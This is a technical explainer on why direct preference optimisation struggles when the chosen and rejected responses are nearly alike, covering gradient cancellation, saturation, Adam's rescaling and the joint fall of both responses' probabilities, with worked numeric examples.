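# Why direct preference optimisation can fail when the preferred and rejected outputs are nearly alike

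## What direct preference optimisation computes

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged better. Training raises the model's probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to pursue the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate reward model to score outputs, then uses reinforcement learning to raise those scores. DPO uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

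Developers of open models began using DPO in late 2023 and still use it. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 among the late-2025 models that used DPO or a close variant, though he considers it a way to get a good model rather than the best one. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes preference data that its developers built for DPO.

When the two responses in a pair are nearly alike and the model already does the task well, the training signal in direct preference optimisation (DPO) can become very small, and the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses can fall together. Both problems follow from the loss function that DPO minimises.

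### From tokens to preferences

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol. At each position the network turns the text so far into a vector (the hidden embedding), computes from it a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

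$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before position $k$. Such products are tiny for long responses, so people usually work with natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If the log-probability falls by 2, the response becomes $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135, times as likely as before. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to 1, so when the probability of one response falls, the total probability of the others rises by the same amount.

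Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before DPO. It trains the model to reproduce given good responses by raising their log-probability. An SFT example contains a right answer but no wrong one, and for some tasks the wrong ones matter a good deal. Suppose a user asks an assistant for the 4 largest numbers in a list of five, and the assistant can call a function that finds them. Here are a correct call and a faulty one:

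```
find_n_largest_numbers  {"nums": [120, 130, 140, 150, 160], "n": 4}
find_n_largest_numbers  {"nums": [120, 130, 140, 150, 160], "n": 5}
```

The faulty call returns the entire list. The request comes from *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025), in which a model inserted mistakes into correct calls to make training pairs. The paper's faulty version has a different mistake: it passes an unnecessary `"n": 4` to a second function, which computes the area of a polygon. Changing the 4 in the correct call to a 5 gives a cleaner case because the two calls then differ only in one argument value.

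A preference pair consists of a chosen response $y_c$ (here the call with 4) and a rejected response $y_r$ (the call with 5). To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about where preferences come from, and DPO borrows the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a rater prefers one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

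$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a reward difference of 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and with a difference of 3, it has a 95% chance.

### The loss in four steps

Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective that RLHF already used. The aim is a model $\pi$ that earns a high reward on average without moving far from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model:

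$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

Step 1 solves this problem exactly. The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own outputs, so dividing by $-\beta$ turns the task into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Up to a constant, that average is itself a KL divergence, between $\pi$ and the distribution

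$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and it reaches its minimum when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best model is therefore the reference model with every response reweighted by its reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and nobody can compute it for a real language model.

Step 2 takes logarithms and solves for the reward. With $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ short for the probabilities that the two models give to $y$, the result is

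$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

Step 3 substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt $x$, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both rewards and cancels.

Step 4 replaces the unknown ideal model $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, and makes the recorded preferences as likely as possible. For one pair the resulting loss is

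$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \rho_c - \beta \rho_r$$

Here $\rho_c = \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)$ is the log-ratio of the chosen response, the amount by which its log-probability has changed since training began, and $\rho_r$ is the same quantity for the rejected response. The full loss is the average over the dataset. Each of the two terms in $m$ is the implicit reward of a response, and $m$ is the margin. The computation needs four numbers per pair, the log-probability of each response under each model. The reference model is frozen, so one can compute its two log-probabilities in advance. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory use.

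The cancellation in step 3 makes DPO practical, but it also means that the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. Step 1 also assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses, whereas a real dataset typically contains only one pair, or a handful, for each prompt. The loss has no term for any other response.

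### The gradient

Training adjusts $\theta$ in small steps against the gradient of the loss, the vector of its derivatives with respect to every parameter. Two facts are enough to find it: the derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the reference model does not depend on $\theta$. For one pair this gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[g_c - g_r\big]$$

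where $g_c$ is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability under the model in training, and $g_r$ is that of the rejected response's.

(Anyone checking this against the appendix of the 2023 paper should know that the chosen and rejected labels are the wrong way round there. The version in its main text is right.)

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the margin is strongly negative, meaning that training has so far moved the pair in the wrong direction, and it shrinks towards 0 as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones without this weight, and on a summarisation task the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over.

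The bracket is a direction in parameter space. Its first term alone would raise the probability of the chosen response, and its second alone would lower that of the rejected one, but because they act on the same parameters, their sum may not do both. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out that at the start of training every pair has a margin of 0 and hence a weight of exactly 1/2. Any difference between pairs in the size of the first update must therefore come from the bracket. If the two gradients inside it nearly cancel, the pair produces almost no update, which is called the vanishing gradient.

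### What a training run logs

People who run DPO rarely look at the formula and instead watch half a dozen curves. The table lists the main ones as defined in the documentation of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely used open-source implementation. The last column gives their values for a single pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the 2023 paper, after training has moved the log-ratio of the chosen response to −2 and that of the rejected response to −6.

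| Logged quantity | Meaning | At the start | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen reward | β times the log-ratio of the chosen response | 0 | −0.2 |
| Rejected reward | β times the log-ratio of the rejected response | 0 | −0.6 |
| Margin | chosen reward minus rejected reward | 0 | 0.4 |
| Accuracy | share of pairs whose chosen reward is the higher | every pair is a tie | counts as correct |
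| Loss | average of −log σ(margin) | 0.693 | 0.513 |
| Gradient norm | length of the gradient vector, before any clipping | depends on the pair | depends on the pair |

The model in training begins as a copy of the reference, so for any model and dataset, all the log-ratios start at 0 and the loss starts at $-\log\sigma(0) = \ln 2$, about 0.693. A sample log in Thinking Machines' *dpo guide*, taken about 8% of the way through a run, shows a loss of 0.684, so training has changed the model very little by that point.

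By every curve in the table, the worked example is going well. The margin is positive, the pair counts as correct and the loss has dropped by about a quarter. Yet the chosen response is now only 0.135 times as likely as it was before training. The rejected response has fared worse, at about one four-hundredth of its former probability, and the loss registers only the difference between the two falls. Had the log-ratios gone to +2 and −2 instead, the margin would again be 0.4 and the loss 0.513, but the chosen response would be more than seven times as likely as at the start. (That outcome is open only to a response whose initial probability was below 0.135, since no probability can exceed 1.)

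In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the name likelihood displacement to this kind of fall, in which the chosen response loses probability even though the loss decreases as intended. Lambert shows it in a training run of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the margin widens while the log-probability of the chosen response drifts down. According to Hugging Face's documentation, DPO typically widens the gap by suppressing rejected responses rather than by promoting chosen ones. Plotting the chosen reward reveals the fall, which plots of margin, accuracy and loss do not. A negative chosen reward means that the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model.

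Accuracy is also easy to misread. It is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has gained probability relative to the rejected one since the start of training, not the share in which the chosen response is more probable. A rejected response can begin with a higher probability than the chosen one, as *ξ-DPO* (2026) notes of datasets whose responses all come from one model. Suppose the chosen response starts at a log-probability of −12 and the rejected one at −10, and training lowers only the rejected one, to −10.5. The pair now counts as correct, even though the model is still about four and a half times as likely to write the rejected response.

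Suppose the SFT model, which serves as the reference model, already handles the tool call well and, at the value of `"n"`, gives the token 4 a probability of 0.97 and the token 5 a probability of 0.02. The margin still starts at 0 and the loss at 0.693, as they would if the model gave both tokens equal probability, because DPO measures the margin relative to the reference model. To bring the margin to 0.4, training has to multiply the odds of 4 against 5, initially about 48 to 1, by $e^4$, or roughly 55.

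### Three ways in which a pair can be hard to separate

Researchers mean at least three different things when they call preference pairs "similar" or "hard to distinguish", and treating these as the same causes a lot of confusion.

One is shared wording, meaning that almost all the tokens in a near-identical pair, such as the two tool calls, are the same and in the same positions. Anyone can measure this overlap by comparing the two texts, without running a model. Cui and colleagues blame it for DPO's failure on their tool-calling data, where the chosen and rejected calls often differ by only a few tokens.

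Another is similarity inside the network. Two responses may share no words and still produce hidden embeddings that point in much the same direction. Razin and colleagues measure this with what they call the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings that the model computes while reading the chosen response, one for each position, and $H_r$ the corresponding sum for the rejected response. Then

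$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, a number that is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. If the two sums coincide, the score is 0. If they are unrelated, it is strongly negative. The score depends on the model as well as on the text, so a pair can be similar for one model and less so for another. In tests on two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, the CHES score picked out the pairs that contributed most to likelihood displacement, and measures of token overlap did not. Shared wording is therefore a poor stand-in for internal similarity in general, although a pair like the two tool calls, with the same text up to the decisive digit and almost none after it, will tend to be similar on both counts.

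In the remaining sense, two responses are nearly alike when they are about equally good, whether or not they share any words. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the label on such a pair is close to a coin flip, and human raters disagree more about these pairs. When Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare summaries from two closely matched systems, pairs of raters agreed 65% of the time, compared with 87% when one system was clearly worse. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, treat distinguishability as a matter of data quality and call DPO's inability to account for it a key limitation. The loss uses only the label, so a narrow win and a large one enter it in the same way, as Lambert also points out in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ does not help, because it depends on how far training has moved the pair and not on how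 much better the chosen response is.

Developers often deal with near-ties before training by scoring the responses and discarding pairs whose scores are close. For its helpfulness data, the LLM-jp-4 team kept a pair only if the judge model's scores for the two responses were at least 2 points apart and the better one scored above 6. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports a mean "margin" of 3.766 for its preference pairs, but this is a difference between judge scores on a scale from 1 to 5, better called a score gap. If those pairs went into a DPO run, the DPO margin would start at 0 for every pair, regardless of its score gap.

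The tool call shows how much these senses can differ. Its two versions are almost the same string, but one is right and the other is wrong, so any rater who read the request could easily choose between them. A filter that removes pairs with small score gaps would keep this pair, provided the judge model penalised the wrong digit, but a filter that removes pairs with similar wording would discard it, even though its label is among the most reliable in the dataset.

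## How the training signal shrinks

For a single preference pair, the DPO gradient is a number multiplied by a vector. Write $d = g_c - g_r$ for the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A step of gradient descent then moves the parameters along

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\; d$$

and the step is small if either factor is small. The vector is short when the two gradients nearly cancel, and the weight is small once the margin has grown. Cancellation therefore slows a pair from the first step, while saturation (the fading of the weight) sets in only after the margin has moved.

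### What cancels in a near-identical pair

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so $d$ is the difference between two sums of token gradients. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) work through this difference for outputs in JSON, a data format full of brackets and repeated field names.

The two calls to `find_n_largest_numbers` are the same up to the value of `"n"`. At every position before that value, the model predicts the same token from the same preceding text, so the same term appears in both sums and the subtraction removes it. The function name and the list of five numbers therefore contribute nothing to the update. As Fodeh and colleagues point out, DPO does not directly help with shared tokens that SFT has left uncertain.

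At the value of `"n"` the tokens differ but the preceding text is still the same, so the model computes one set of scores for the whole vocabulary and reads both probabilities from it. Raising the log-probability of a token with probability $p$ means raising its own score with strength $1-p$ and lowering every other token's score with a strength equal to that token's probability. With 0.97 on the token 4 and 0.02 on the token 5, the parts are:

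| Score of | From raising the log-probability of 4 | From lowering the log-probability of 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| the token 4 | +0.03 | +0.97 | +1 |
| the token 5 | −0.02 | −0.98 | −1 |
| all other tokens together | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0 |

The probabilities drop out of the sum. Had the model given 4 and 5 a probability of 0.5 each, the last column would be the same. SFT on the correct call would use only the first column, and its signal of 0.03 would shrink further as the model improved. So at the one token that matters, a confident model gets a much larger signal from the difference vector than from SFT, and nearly all of the upward pressure on 4 comes from the rejected call. (The factor $\beta\sigma(-m)$ then scales it down, to 0.05 at the start of training if $\beta$ is 0.1.)

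The size of the update here depends on the gradients with respect to the token scores, because scores are what the network computes. Gradients with respect to probabilities are more uneven, since the derivative of $\log p$ is $1/p$, which is about 1 for the token 4 and 50 for the token 5. *3D-Properties* (2024) derives an extreme version of this imbalance, in which the rejected response's gradient becomes very large and the chosen one's very small, but also finds that the gradients on the token scores are of the same scale.

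The signal of ±1 can shrink as it passes from the scores to the parameters. In a standard output layer, each token's score is the inner product of the hidden embedding and that token's output vector. By the chain rule, the signal reaching the hidden embedding is the output vector of 4 minus the output vector of 5. If the network represents the two digits by similar vectors, this difference is small, and the layers below receive a weak signal. They would receive a stronger one if the call with 4 were compared with a call that had an unrelated word in its place.

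Only closing brackets and an end marker follow the digit. Their gradients don't cancel exactly, because the text before them differs by one character between the two calls. But the model gives these tokens a probability close to 1 after either digit, so their gradients are close to zero in both calls and nearly cancel.

In longer outputs, the contributions of tokens after the first difference can add up. Fodeh and colleagues call the result gradient dilution, meaning that updates go to punctuation and field names that have no bearing on whether the answer is right. In their two datasets, one of messages between patients and clinicians and one of scientific text, the tokens that determine correctness make up only 20.0% and 13.4% of the average output. Counting tokens overstates the problem, for the reason just given about closing brackets. But the team also measured where the gradient went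 during training, and under DPO and its variants a visible share went to punctuation and other uninformative tokens. An early difference causes more dilution than a late one because it leaves more text in which the two sums can differ.

Cui and colleagues blamed shared wording for DPO's failure on their tool calls. Shared wording could cause this by making part of the training signal cancel, but the part that cancels exactly is not something the model needed to learn from the pair. Cancellation does harm only if the remaining signal is too small to change the model in the available training time, or too small compared with the signal from the rest of the batch.

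### How fast the margin grows

A step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $\eta\beta\sigma(-m)\,d$. The gap between the two log-ratios changes, to a first approximation, by the inner product of that step with $d$ itself, and the margin is $\beta$ times the gap. Hence

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\beta^2\,\sigma(-m)\,\lVert d \rVert^2$$

The length of $d$ enters twice, once because a short gradient makes a short step and again because a step of any given length has less effect on this pair's margin. If $d$ is a tenth as long, the margin grows a hundredth as fast. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived the squared norm as the reason why a DPO step on a pair cannot, to first order, reduce that pair's own margin. (They measure the margin without the factor $\beta$, so their formula has one $\beta$ fewer.)

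Suppose each token on which two responses differ contributes a vector of the same length to the gradient, and these vectors point in unrelated directions. The squared gradient norm for a pair of essays with 100 such tokens would then be 100 times that for a pair with one, and at the same learning rate the essays' margin would initially grow 100 times as fast. Real gradients don't fit these assumptions exactly, but a developer who sets the learning rate on open-ended chat data and then switches to near-identical tool calls should expect the margin to grow more slowly at first.

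Some variants of DPO average each log-ratio over the tokens of the response instead of summing. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the growth formula for that case. If both responses have the same length, averaging divides $d$ by that length, and so divides the squared norm by the length squared. For a call of 40 tokens, the squared norm is 1,600 times smaller. A larger $\beta$ partly offsets this reduction, and Wu and colleagues trained with a $\beta$ of 1 instead of the usual 0.1.

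One can also ask how long a pair takes to reach a given margin. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* analyses DPO with a linearised model, in which the gradients of the responses keep the values they had at the start. In that model $d$ is constant, and adding up many small steps on a single pair gives the number of steps $N$ needed to bring the margin from 0 to $m$:

$$\eta\,\beta^2\,\lVert d \rVert^2\, N \approx m + e^{m} - 1$$

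The right-hand side is 0.89 for a margin of 0.4 and 22.1 for a margin of 3. Cancellation makes each step add less to the left-hand side. The exponential on the right represents saturation, which makes the margin grow far more slowly when it is large than when it is small.

The same paper illustrates short difference vectors with a programming task whose correct answer is `max(xs)`, the largest number in a list. The faulty answer `min(xs)` returns the smallest number instead. The faulty answer `max(0, max(xs))` returns the largest number but wrongly replaces negative results with zero, so it contrasts less with the correct answer. Such near misses are common when the rejected answers come from a model as capable as the one in training. When the team replaced them with wrong answers from a 1-billion-parameter model to train a 14-billion-parameter model, the larger model solved 63.28% of programming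 problems, up from 59.73%.

This is consistent with the cancellation account but doesn't establish it. Margins and likelihoods tracked during training did not reproduce the ranking of the sources of rejected answers, though one would expect them to if the speed of margin growth were the full explanation. Rejected answers reassigned to the wrong prompts also trained better models than gibberish of the same length, so part of the benefit did not depend on the contrast within a pair.

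### Whether a loss of ln 2 stalls training

A common explanation for DPO's trouble with similar responses is that their implicit rewards are almost equal, so the loss stays at the constant $-\log\sigma(0) = \ln 2$ and the optimiser has no signal to learn from. Xu, Murray and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about translation in *X-ALMA*.

The argument relies on the value of the loss, but the gradient depends on its slope. Every pair starts at that value, including pairs that go on to train well, and the slope of the loss with respect to the margin there is −1/2, half the steepest possible slope. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion, that when the model cannot yet tell the responses apart, the weight is about 0.5 and the gradient is strong.

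This overcorrects, because a very short vector multiplied by a weight of 0.5 is still very short. The guide also states that there is little gradient when the model matches the reference and already gives the chosen response a high probability. That is wrong for the tool calls, where the weight is 0.5 and the signal on the two digits is ±1, whatever the probability.

Suppose we train two pairs separately with the same learning rate, and the squared norm of $d$ is 100 for the first pair and 1 for the second. By the time the first pair has a margin of 0.4 and a loss of 0.513, the second has a margin of about 0.004 and a loss of 0.691. The second pair's implicit rewards are still nearly equal because its smaller $d$ makes the margin grow more slowly.

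Only the argument's premise holds, that similar responses tend to keep similar implicit rewards. This is true whatever changes the parameters. To first order, no change $\Delta\theta$, including one caused by other pairs in the dataset, can alter the margin by more than $\beta\,\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$. So a loss that is still near 0.693 after many steps suggests that something is wrong, but the cause could be cancellation, a learning rate set too low, or a dataset in which some margins rise while others fall. Logging the gradient norm before clipping helps to distinguish these causes.

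### What Adam changes

So far the optimiser has been plain gradient descent, which hardly anyone uses for language models. Wu and colleagues trained with AdamW, as did the team behind *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*. AdamW is a version of Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If all gradients become ten times smaller, both parts of the fraction shrink by the same factor and the step stays the same size. (The rescaling fails only when gradients are so tiny that a small constant in the denominator, there to prevent division by zero, takes over.)

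A dataset made up entirely of near-identical pairs therefore need not train slowly just because its gradients are short. In the idealised case where the gradient never changes, Adam moves each parameter by the learning rate $\eta$ in the direction that gradient descent would take, and the margin grows by

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\beta \sum_i |d_i|$$

where $d_i$ is the component of $d$ for parameter $i$. The length of $d$ now enters once instead of twice. A vector a tenth as long costs a factor of 10, where gradient descent would have cost a factor of 100. Wu and colleagues say of their own growth formula that it models neither AdamW nor the averaging over a batch, and the same goes for every formula above that contains $\lVert d\rVert^2$.

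Adam cannot correct this imbalance within a batch because it rescales only the average gradient. If one tool-call pair has a gradient a tenth as long as those of the 63 chat pairs in its batch, its share of the average is just as small after rescaling. Gradient clipping doesn't help either, because it can only shorten the whole batch's gradient, which it does when the length exceeds a ceiling (0.5 in the runs by Wu and colleagues and 0.2 in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*).

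Noise is the other limit. Suppose a parameter's gradient averages $\mu$ across batches and fluctuates around that average with standard deviation $s$. Adam's average step is then roughly

$$\eta\,\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^2 + s^2}}$$

If $\mu$ and $s$ are equal, the average step is $0.71\,\eta$. Shrinking both tenfold doesn't change it. Shrinking only $\mu$ tenfold reduces the average step to $0.10\,\eta$, but individual steps stay about as long as the learning rate allows, so the parameter moves mostly at random. With Adam, the signal-to-noise ratio therefore matters more than the length of the gradient.

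When shared tokens, such as those in a function name, cancel exactly, their noise disappears along with their signal. A pair that differs only in its final digit may therefore produce a small gradient with unusually little noise. Training suffers when something weakens the signal but leaves the noise, such as long stretches of text after the first difference, larger gradients from other pairs in the batch, or labels that contradict one another. Larger batches reduce the noise slowly, since using four times as many independent pairs only halves $s$.

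### When the weight fades too soon

Because the margin measures progress since the reference model, the weight can fade while the model still gives the rejected response more probability.

A model's log-probability gap is $\log\pi(y_c \mid x) - \log\pi(y_r \mid x)$, which is positive when the model gives the chosen response more probability. The DPO margin is $\beta$ times the result of subtracting the reference model's gap from the gap of the model in training. Suppose the reference gap is −5, which makes the rejected response about 148 times as likely as the chosen one, and training has raised the gap to −2. The rejected response is still 7.4 times as likely, but with $\beta = 1$ the margin is already 3 and the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.047.

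| Gap of the model in training | Weight, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 1, reference gap replaced by 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (start) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.993 |
| −4 | 0.269 | 0.475 | 0.982 |
| −3 | 0.119 | 0.450 | 0.953 |
| −2 | 0.047 | 0.426 | 0.881 |
| −1 | 0.018 | 0.401 | 0.731 |
| 0 (equally likely) | 0.007 | 0.378 | 0.500 |

Under the step-count formula with $\beta = 1$, moving the gap from −5 to −2 takes 22 units of training, and moving it from −2 to 0 takes another 130. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight barely changes over the same distance, so there is no such slowdown. Whether a pair will stall depends on the product of $\beta$ and the size of the reference gap.

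Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this fading "premature satisfaction". They computed reference gaps on UltraFeedback for several versions of Llama 3 8B (2024). Even for a version already trained on preferences with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, about 45% of the gaps were negative. A better reference model therefore reduces the problem but leaves much of it.

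Their remedy, HyPO, replaces the reference gap with 0 when the gap is negative and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. The last column of the table shows the resulting weight, which stays above 0.5 until the model ranks the pair correctly.

Trained from the same starting model with the same data and settings, DPO made the chosen response more probable than the rejected one in 55.9% of evaluation pairs, and HyPO did so in 60.4%. When a judge model compared the two systems' answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, HyPO won 55.9% of the time. These moderate gains are more informative than the paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2%, because the version behind that figure also used a stronger reference model and a constant that requires a larger margin from every pair. On Llama 3, this full version beat DPO by an average of 8.9 percentage points in win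 rate. Without the two additions it still won by 4.7 points, so the change to the reference gap accounts for about half of the gain.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of HyPO. Sometimes the reference model gives the rejected response more probability because the label is wrong, and HyPO then trains harder on the mistaken label than DPO would.

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the same problem from theory. In the RLHF solution on which DPO is based, the best model's gap equals the reference gap plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. If the reference gap is −5, the reward difference is 3 and $\beta$ is 1, the best model has a gap of −2 and still gives the rejected response more probability. They estimate that this happens for 45.5% of pairs with Llama 3 8B Instruct and $\beta = 0.1$. In their data, the reward term averages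 0.20 and the reference gap has a standard deviation of 46.69, so the estimate is close to the share of pairs with a negative reference gap.

The fading is therefore less obviously a defect. In that example, a gap of −2 is the right stopping point under the RLHF objective, because the penalty for moving further from the reference model would outweigh the reward. The fading is a defect if the goal is to make chosen responses more probable than rejected ones, as Yang and colleagues want. They define an undesirable region, where a pair's gap has improved on the reference but is still negative, and argue that DPO can get stuck there as its gradient weakens.

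"Trapped" is too strong a word, because nothing special happens to the weight as the gap approaches 0, and for a single pair the update keeps the right direction and never quite vanishes. Over a run of fixed length, though, very slow learning may have the same result as being trapped. The paper also describes the gradient as small whenever the reference gap is strongly negative, which cannot be true at the start of training, when the weight is 0.5 for every pair.

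Their experiment supports the practical version of the claim. They deliberately damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the remainder. The share of pairs in the undesirable region rose from zero as training began, then fell as some pairs crossed to a positive gap, but under DPO many stayed just below 0. With their own method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), most pairs reached a positive gap. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for answer length, DPO's win rates were between 15.5% and 17.2% and CPO's between 24.3% and 27.6%. With an undamaged reference model and an older judge, the difference was much smaller, at 25.1% for DPO and 26.6% for CPO.

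CPO subtracts an extra amount from the margin inside the loss, which keeps the weight high for longer. The published formula for that amount contains the reciprocal of each response's probability under the reference model. For a whole response with a log-probability of −50, the reciprocal exceeds $10^{21}$, which would hold the weight at 1 throughout, so the working code presumably rescales it. Yang and colleagues also tested a clipped reference gap, the core of HyPO, which scored 23.9% against CPO's 34.0%. They didn't include plain DPO in that comparison, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that clipping improves on DPO.

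Gaps with a standard deviation near 47 arise because the log-probability of a response is a sum over all its tokens. In pairs of long, unrelated answers, a modest difference in length can produce a gap of that size. A negative gap may therefore mostly reflect the chosen answer's greater length. With a reference gap of −47 and $\beta = 0.1$, the weight has fallen to 0.009 by the time the two responses are equally likely.

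Near-identical pairs mostly avoid this saturation. Their log-probability gap comes from a handful of tokens, and in the two tool calls almost entirely from one. Even if the reference model gave the right digit a probability of 0.001 and the wrong one 0.99, the gap would be only −6.9, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the weight would still be 0.33 when the two digits became equally likely. At that setting, a tool-call pair that fails to train is far more likely to fail because the difference vector is short than because the weight has shrunk. With $\beta = 1$, the weight at the same point would be 0.001, and saturation would be a serious problem for tool calls too.

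## Why the probabilities of both responses fall together

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so a model can reduce it while both responses lose probability. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a small example where the loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, with $a$ the probability of the chosen response and $b$ that of the rejected one. The loss reaches its minimum whenever $b$ is 0, for any positive $a$. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) plots the loss for a reference model that gives the two responses probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. The loss is again lowest along the whole edge of the plot where the rejected response has probability 0.

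The loss doesn't prevent a joint fall, but that alone doesn't explain why one happens. The derivative of the loss is $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ with respect to the chosen response's log-probability and $+\beta\sigma(-m)$ with respect to the rejected response's. If training could move the two log-probabilities separately, each step would raise the chosen response's and lower the rejected response's by the same amount. But training changes the network's parameters, which affect both log-probabilities.

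### What one step does to each response

Yuan and colleagues, in their 2024 analysis of margin-based losses, worked out what a single step of gradient descent on a single pair does to each response. The step moves the parameters along $g_c - g_r$, and each log-probability changes, to first order, by the inner product of its own gradient with that step:

$$\Delta \log \pi_c \approx C\big(\lVert g_c\rVert^2 - \langle g_c, g_r\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_r \approx C\big(\langle g_c, g_r\rangle - \lVert g_r\rVert^2\big)$$

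Here $C = \eta\beta\sigma(-m)$. This effect is called gradient entanglement, because the change in each response's probability depends on the gradient of the other. The chosen response loses probability when the inner product of the two gradients exceeds the squared norm of the chosen response's gradient.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with a chosen gradient of $(1, 0)$ and a rejected gradient of $(1.5, 0.5)$. The inner product is 1.5, and the squared norms are 1 and 2.5. With $C = 1$, the chosen log-probability changes by $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ and the rejected one by $1.5 - 2.5 = -1.0$. The difference between them grows by 0.5, so the margin grows by $0.5\beta$ and the loss falls. Increasing the first parameter makes both responses more likely. Promoting the chosen response would raise that parameter by 1, but suppressing the rejected response would lower it by 1.5. The net decrease of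 0.5 makes both responses less likely.

| Chosen gradient | Rejected gradient | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | +1.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

In the last row, the two gradients are swapped and both responses become more probable. To first order, the chosen response cannot become less probable while the rejected one becomes more probable, because, as shown earlier, a step on a pair cannot reduce that pair's margin.

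Dividing the condition by the lengths of both gradients gives a more useful form. The chosen response falls when

$$\cos(g_c, g_r) > \frac{\lVert g_c\rVert}{\lVert g_r\rVert}$$

In the worked example, the cosine is 0.95 and the ratio is 0.63. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the chosen response's probability can fall only if its gradient is shorter than the rejected response's. If the gradients have equal length, the step still raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, however closely the gradients align, though perhaps only slightly.

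Yuan and colleagues (2024) report that the gradient for the rejected response was often larger than the gradient for the preferred one. When they trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with DPO on a summarisation dataset, the log-probabilities of both responses tended to fall.

### Why a likely response falls more easily

The chosen gradient is short when the model already gives the chosen response a high probability, because the response's pushes on the token scores, described earlier, all go to zero as the probabilities of its tokens approach 1. The derivation in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) also implies that these pushes go to zero. A shorter gradient lowers the threshold on the right-hand side of the inequality.

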